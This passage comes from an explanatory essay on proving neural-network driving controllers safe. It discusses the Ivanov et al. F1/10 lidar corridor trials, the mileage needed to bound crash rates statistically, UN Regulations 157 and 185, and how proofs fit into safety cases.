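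Even in a simulator, the timing assumption doesn't hold automatically. Ghalan and colleagues had to make sure each steering command took effect in the time step for which the network had issued it, and they switched off the background loading of texture detail. A real car has no such settings. At 20 mph, the speed they used, a command that arrives one control step late takes effect 1.8 metres further down the road.

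A proof applies to a car only if the car's software computes the same commands as the verified network, and identical weights do not guarantee this. To save time and energy, a car's chip may run the network with 8-bit numbers, whereas the verifier typically uses 32-bit numbers, and the rounding can change the commands. Developers may also be tempted to install a different network because it drives better. For example, if a manufacturer verified one of Ghalan and colleagues' small networks but installed the large network that the small one imitates, it would have no proof for its car.

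The premises can also fail together, as in heavy rain, so evidence gathered separately for each one on dry days doesn't show that the theorem applies in the rain.

### A verified racing car in a real corridor

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) tested how well such premises hold by verifying neural networks and then letting them drive a real F1/10, a small racing car. The F1/10 can reach 40 mph, but they ran it at constant throttle with a top speed of about 2.4 m/s. The car had to drive along a corridor and take a 90-degree right turn without hitting the walls.

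The car's motion followed a bicycle model with two state variables for position, one for speed and one for heading. Each network received only lidar distances, ten times a second, and chose a steering angle of up to 15 degrees either way. It had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 units each. Ivanov and colleagues trained the networks by reinforcement learning, rewarding every step without a crash and penalizing sharp steering. They included the penalty partly because smooth steering is easier to verify.

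A full lidar scan had 1,081 rays, far too many for the verification tool, so most of the networks used 21. The sensor model computes each ray's length from the corridor's geometry. If a wall is d metres away and the ray makes an angle φ with the shortest line to it, the lidar should measure

d / cos φ

This formula causes two difficulties. First, a small uncertainty in the car's heading becomes a large uncertainty in some of the network's inputs. With the wall one metre away, turning a ray from 75 to 76 degrees lengthens it by 27 centimetres, while turning it from 0 to 1 degree lengthens it by less than a millimetre. Second, near the corner, a ray may hit either of two walls, so the verifier has to follow both possibilities.

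The proof assumes that the car starts within a 20-centimetre-wide strip in the middle of the corridor. It covers the next 7 seconds, enough for the car to pass the turn and get about halfway down the next corridor. Throughout, the car must stay at least 0.3 metres from both walls. The tool, Verisig, split the strip into pieces 0.5 centimetres wide, and into narrower ones if that failed. It verified 10 of the 12 networks that used 21 lidar rays. Each of these proofs took between about 50 and 470 hours of processor time in total, though the pieces could run in parallel. At most a fifth of that time went on the network, and the rest on the car's motion and the lidar.

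The verification tool was near its limit with 41 rays. It finished 98 of 100 pieces for one such network, and Ivanov and colleagues stopped work on the other two pieces after 24 hours. The tool failed on a larger network with 41 rays and on both networks with 61 rays.

They then drove all twelve 21-ray networks in a real corridor with the same dimensions as the model. Each network made ten runs with most reflective surfaces covered and ten with the corridor unchanged. The table groups the results by how hard the proof was.

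| Networks | Runs without a crash, surfaces covered | Runs without a crash, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 7 verified in 0.5 cm pieces | 64 of 70 | 52 of 70 |
| 3 verified only in 0.2 cm pieces | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| 2 not verified | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The verified networks crashed in 10 of 100 runs even with the surfaces covered, although the theorem rules out all of these crashes. Ivanov and colleagues trace them to lidar faults that they could not completely eliminate. When a shiny surface deflects a ray, the lidar detects nothing in that direction, so the network may receive a distance of 5 metres, the model's maximum, for a wall right beside the car. The sensor model does not include such readings. For undeflected rays the model was fairly accurate, with over 90% of measured distances within 5 centimetres of the prediction.

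Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlated strongly with safe driving in the covered corridor. Their evidence is weak, because the two unverified networks did slightly better there than the ten verified ones. Those two may have failed verification because the tool's bounds were loose.

In the uncovered corridor, the seven networks that were easy to verify did better than the others. However, six of them were trained with the same algorithm, TD3, and the seventh, trained with an older algorithm, crashed in eight of its ten runs. The training may therefore explain the difference better than the proof does. One possible link between ease of verification and performance is that a network whose steering reacts strongly to small input changes is both harder to verify and more easily misled by a false distance.

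Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the fault in simulation by running four of the networks with five rays randomly missing around the turn, and between 24% and 83% of the runs were safe. The two networks that did badly in this simulation also did badly in the real corridor. But attempts to train a network that tolerated the missing rays failed. A proof that covered missing rays would therefore have needed a better controller, even with a faster verification tool.

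The later trial by Rober and colleagues on a four-legged robot tested a different claim, because nobody had proved the robot's controller safe beforehand.

### What mileage can show

Driving on public roads tests all the premises at once, including any that nobody thought to write down. Suppose crashes of a certain kind happen at an average rate of p per mile, independently of one another. The chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn reaches about 3. After n miles without such a crash, a developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that

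p ≤ 3/n

Kalra and Paddock (2016) made this kind of calculation famous with *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to do that. Zhao and colleagues cite the report for the claim that testing would require tens of billions of miles to cover all possible scenarios.

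Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes more driving than showing that it is no worse. Over the 6.62 billion kilometres estimated in the first section, human drivers would have ten fatal accidents and a fleet twice as safe would have about five. But a fleet no safer than human drivers would also have five or fewer about 7% of the time by luck, so even this distance is only just enough.

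In 2016 these distances were a strong argument that road testing could not settle the question. Waymo's 200 million miles now come close to the smallest of them. Even if none of those miles had involved a death, the upper limit on the death rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles, still above the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes fewer miles of driving. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers on similar roads in the same cities, using data up to January 2025 (*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, 2025). The driverless cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. The researchers work for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage, but the crash data come from reports that the US regulator requires.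 No theorem discussed above provides comparable evidence about pedestrians in real traffic.

This result is an average over the places and conditions in which the cars drove. Suppose a fleet has one crash per million miles on dry roads and 20 per million on snow. If 1% of its miles are on snow, its overall rate is about 1.2 per million. In a city where 20% of the miles are on snow, the same cars would have 4.8 crashes per million miles. If the fleet has never driven on snow, its record gives no limit on the crash rate there, because n is zero.

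A new software version raises the same problem. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles a month and receives an update every month. If only miles under the current version count, a month without a death supports an upper limit of only 30 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 25 times the human rate. Developers therefore need separate evidence that the new version is similar enough to the old one for the earlier miles to count.

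Zhao and colleagues rate formal methods above simulation and road tests for how little work it takes to check an update, because a small change to the system often needs only a small change to the proof. A proof that uses the network's weights is an exception, because retraining changes the weights and the computer has to calculate the bounds again.

### Why a proof gives no crash rate

Mileage gives a rate without explaining it. A theorem does neither until someone adds probabilities for its premises. Let F₁ to F₆ be the events that each of the six premises fails at some point during a drive. If the theorem is correct, a crash of the kind that it rules out can happen only if at least one premise fails, so

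P(crash) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + … + P(F₆)

If each premise fails on one drive in 10,000, the crash rate is at most six in 10,000 drives, even if the failures aren't independent. The actual rate may be much lower, because a failed premise often doesn't cause a crash. In the uncovered corridor, for example, Ivanov and colleagues' verified networks completed 64 of 100 runs without a crash, even though reflections kept violating the sensor model.

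Somebody still has to measure the six probabilities, and the 3/n limit applies again to rare failures. But a fleet can record many premise failures that don't lead to a crash. For instance, it can count every leading car that brakes harder than 8 m/s² and compare the count with what the proof assumes. This makes a wrong assumption easier to discover than crashes alone would.

### From automated lane keeping to driverless cars

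Regulators have to decide which of this evidence a manufacturer must provide. UN Regulation 157 (2020) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car on motorways without the driver watching the road, although the driver must take over on request. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026) groups the regulation with lower-level driver assistance. That appears to be a mistake, since Zhao and colleagues list Mercedes-Benz's approved system of this type as level 3, the lowest level at which the driver may look away.

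Despite its name, Regulation 157 requires more than staying in the lane. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and a model of a competent and careful driver helps to define "preventable". For a slower car that cuts in and keeps its speed, the regulation gives a formula. The system has to avoid a collision if, when the other car enters the lane, the time to collision in seconds is more than

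v_rel / (2 × 6) + 0.35

where v_rel is the difference in speed in metres per second. Multiplying by v_rel turns this into a distance: the gap that closes during a reaction time of 0.35 seconds and braking at 6 m/s². For a speed difference of 10 m/s, it is 11.8 metres.

This formula has the same structure as the safe-distance rules, so a verifier could use it directly to define the start set I. It excludes the hardest case in the section on safe distance, a car that cuts in and immediately brakes. For pedestrians, the regulation specifies a person who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. A system can therefore pass without being able to avoid a running child or someone who steps out from behind a van.

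The newest rules also apply to driverless cars. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum voted on draft Regulation 185 on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving, but the vote did not bring it into force. In a treaty notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the contracting parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation counts as adopted and takes effect at the end of that period, in late January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave only about a month as the time for it to take effect.

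The forum also adopted a parallel Global Technical Regulation for countries that work under a different treaty, including the United States, China and Canada. It is a template rather than binding law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of it, and a country that can't do so must explain why to the forum in writing. Inside Global Tech reported in May 2026 that the United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force.

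Both texts require a car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Regulation 157 gives a formula for a cut-in, but the new rules largely leave manufacturers to show that their cars meet this standard. Japan's representative explained, in a session recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), that the new rules rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* adds that manufacturers should explain how they determine what a careful driver would do, and that no single approach is preferred.

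This flexibility leaves room for proofs, but it also lets people dispute the sets a proof uses. In May 2026, the experts discussed whether "other road users" should include animals. The draft already describes animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether the wider definition would oblige a car to respond to insects. They postponed the decision, but a verifier has to make it, because W must either include deer or exclude them.

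### Proofs in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Several industry standards shape what goes into one. ISO 26262 deals with components that fail. ISO 21448 covers hazards that remain when nothing is broken, such as a working camera that can't see through glare. It aims to reduce both the unsafe situations developers know about and those they have not yet discovered. UL 4600 covers the safety case for an autonomous product as a whole.

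A proof contributes to the aim of ISO 21448 by covering a whole set of situations, but it can't reveal a condition missing from the set's description. For example, if nobody thought of reflective walls, a proof about lidar in a corridor won't reveal them, but ten runs in the real corridor probably will.

Neither these standards nor Regulation 157 requires a formal proof. UN News lists simulation, track tests and real-world trials as the means of validation under the new UN rules. A manufacturer can submit a proof as evidence for one claim in its safety case, for example that fog doesn't cause a certain steering network to steer the car out of its lane at 20 mph. The safety case also needs evidence that the image set represents real fog, that the car holds that speed and that it runs the same network. The new rules require manufacturers to show that their virtual test tools are credible. A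 proof about simulated images depends on the same simulator, so some of that evidence could also support the proof.

An independent assessor could also repeat the calculation without driving the car. Ghalan and colleagues point out that the assessor would need the network's weights and architecture, which a road test does not require. A manufacturer that treats its weights as a trade secret would have to share them with the assessor or ask the assessor to trust the manufacturer's calculation.

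Zhao and colleagues suggest that authorities could measure how much of the operational design domain a developer has shown to be safe, as the ratio

r = N_safe / N_ODD

where N_ODD is the number of tests needed to cover the whole domain and N_safe is the number with a safe result. The authority would then set a minimum for r. In the camera-guided braking benchmark, however, even a perfect controller could be proved safe in only about 67% of the cells, because each of the others contains starts from which full braking comes too late. An authority that required 90% would reject every possible car. It would first have to remove the cases in which no controller could avoid a crash, and road tests can't identify them, since a crash in a test shows only that one controller failed. Showing that every controller would have failed takes a proof.
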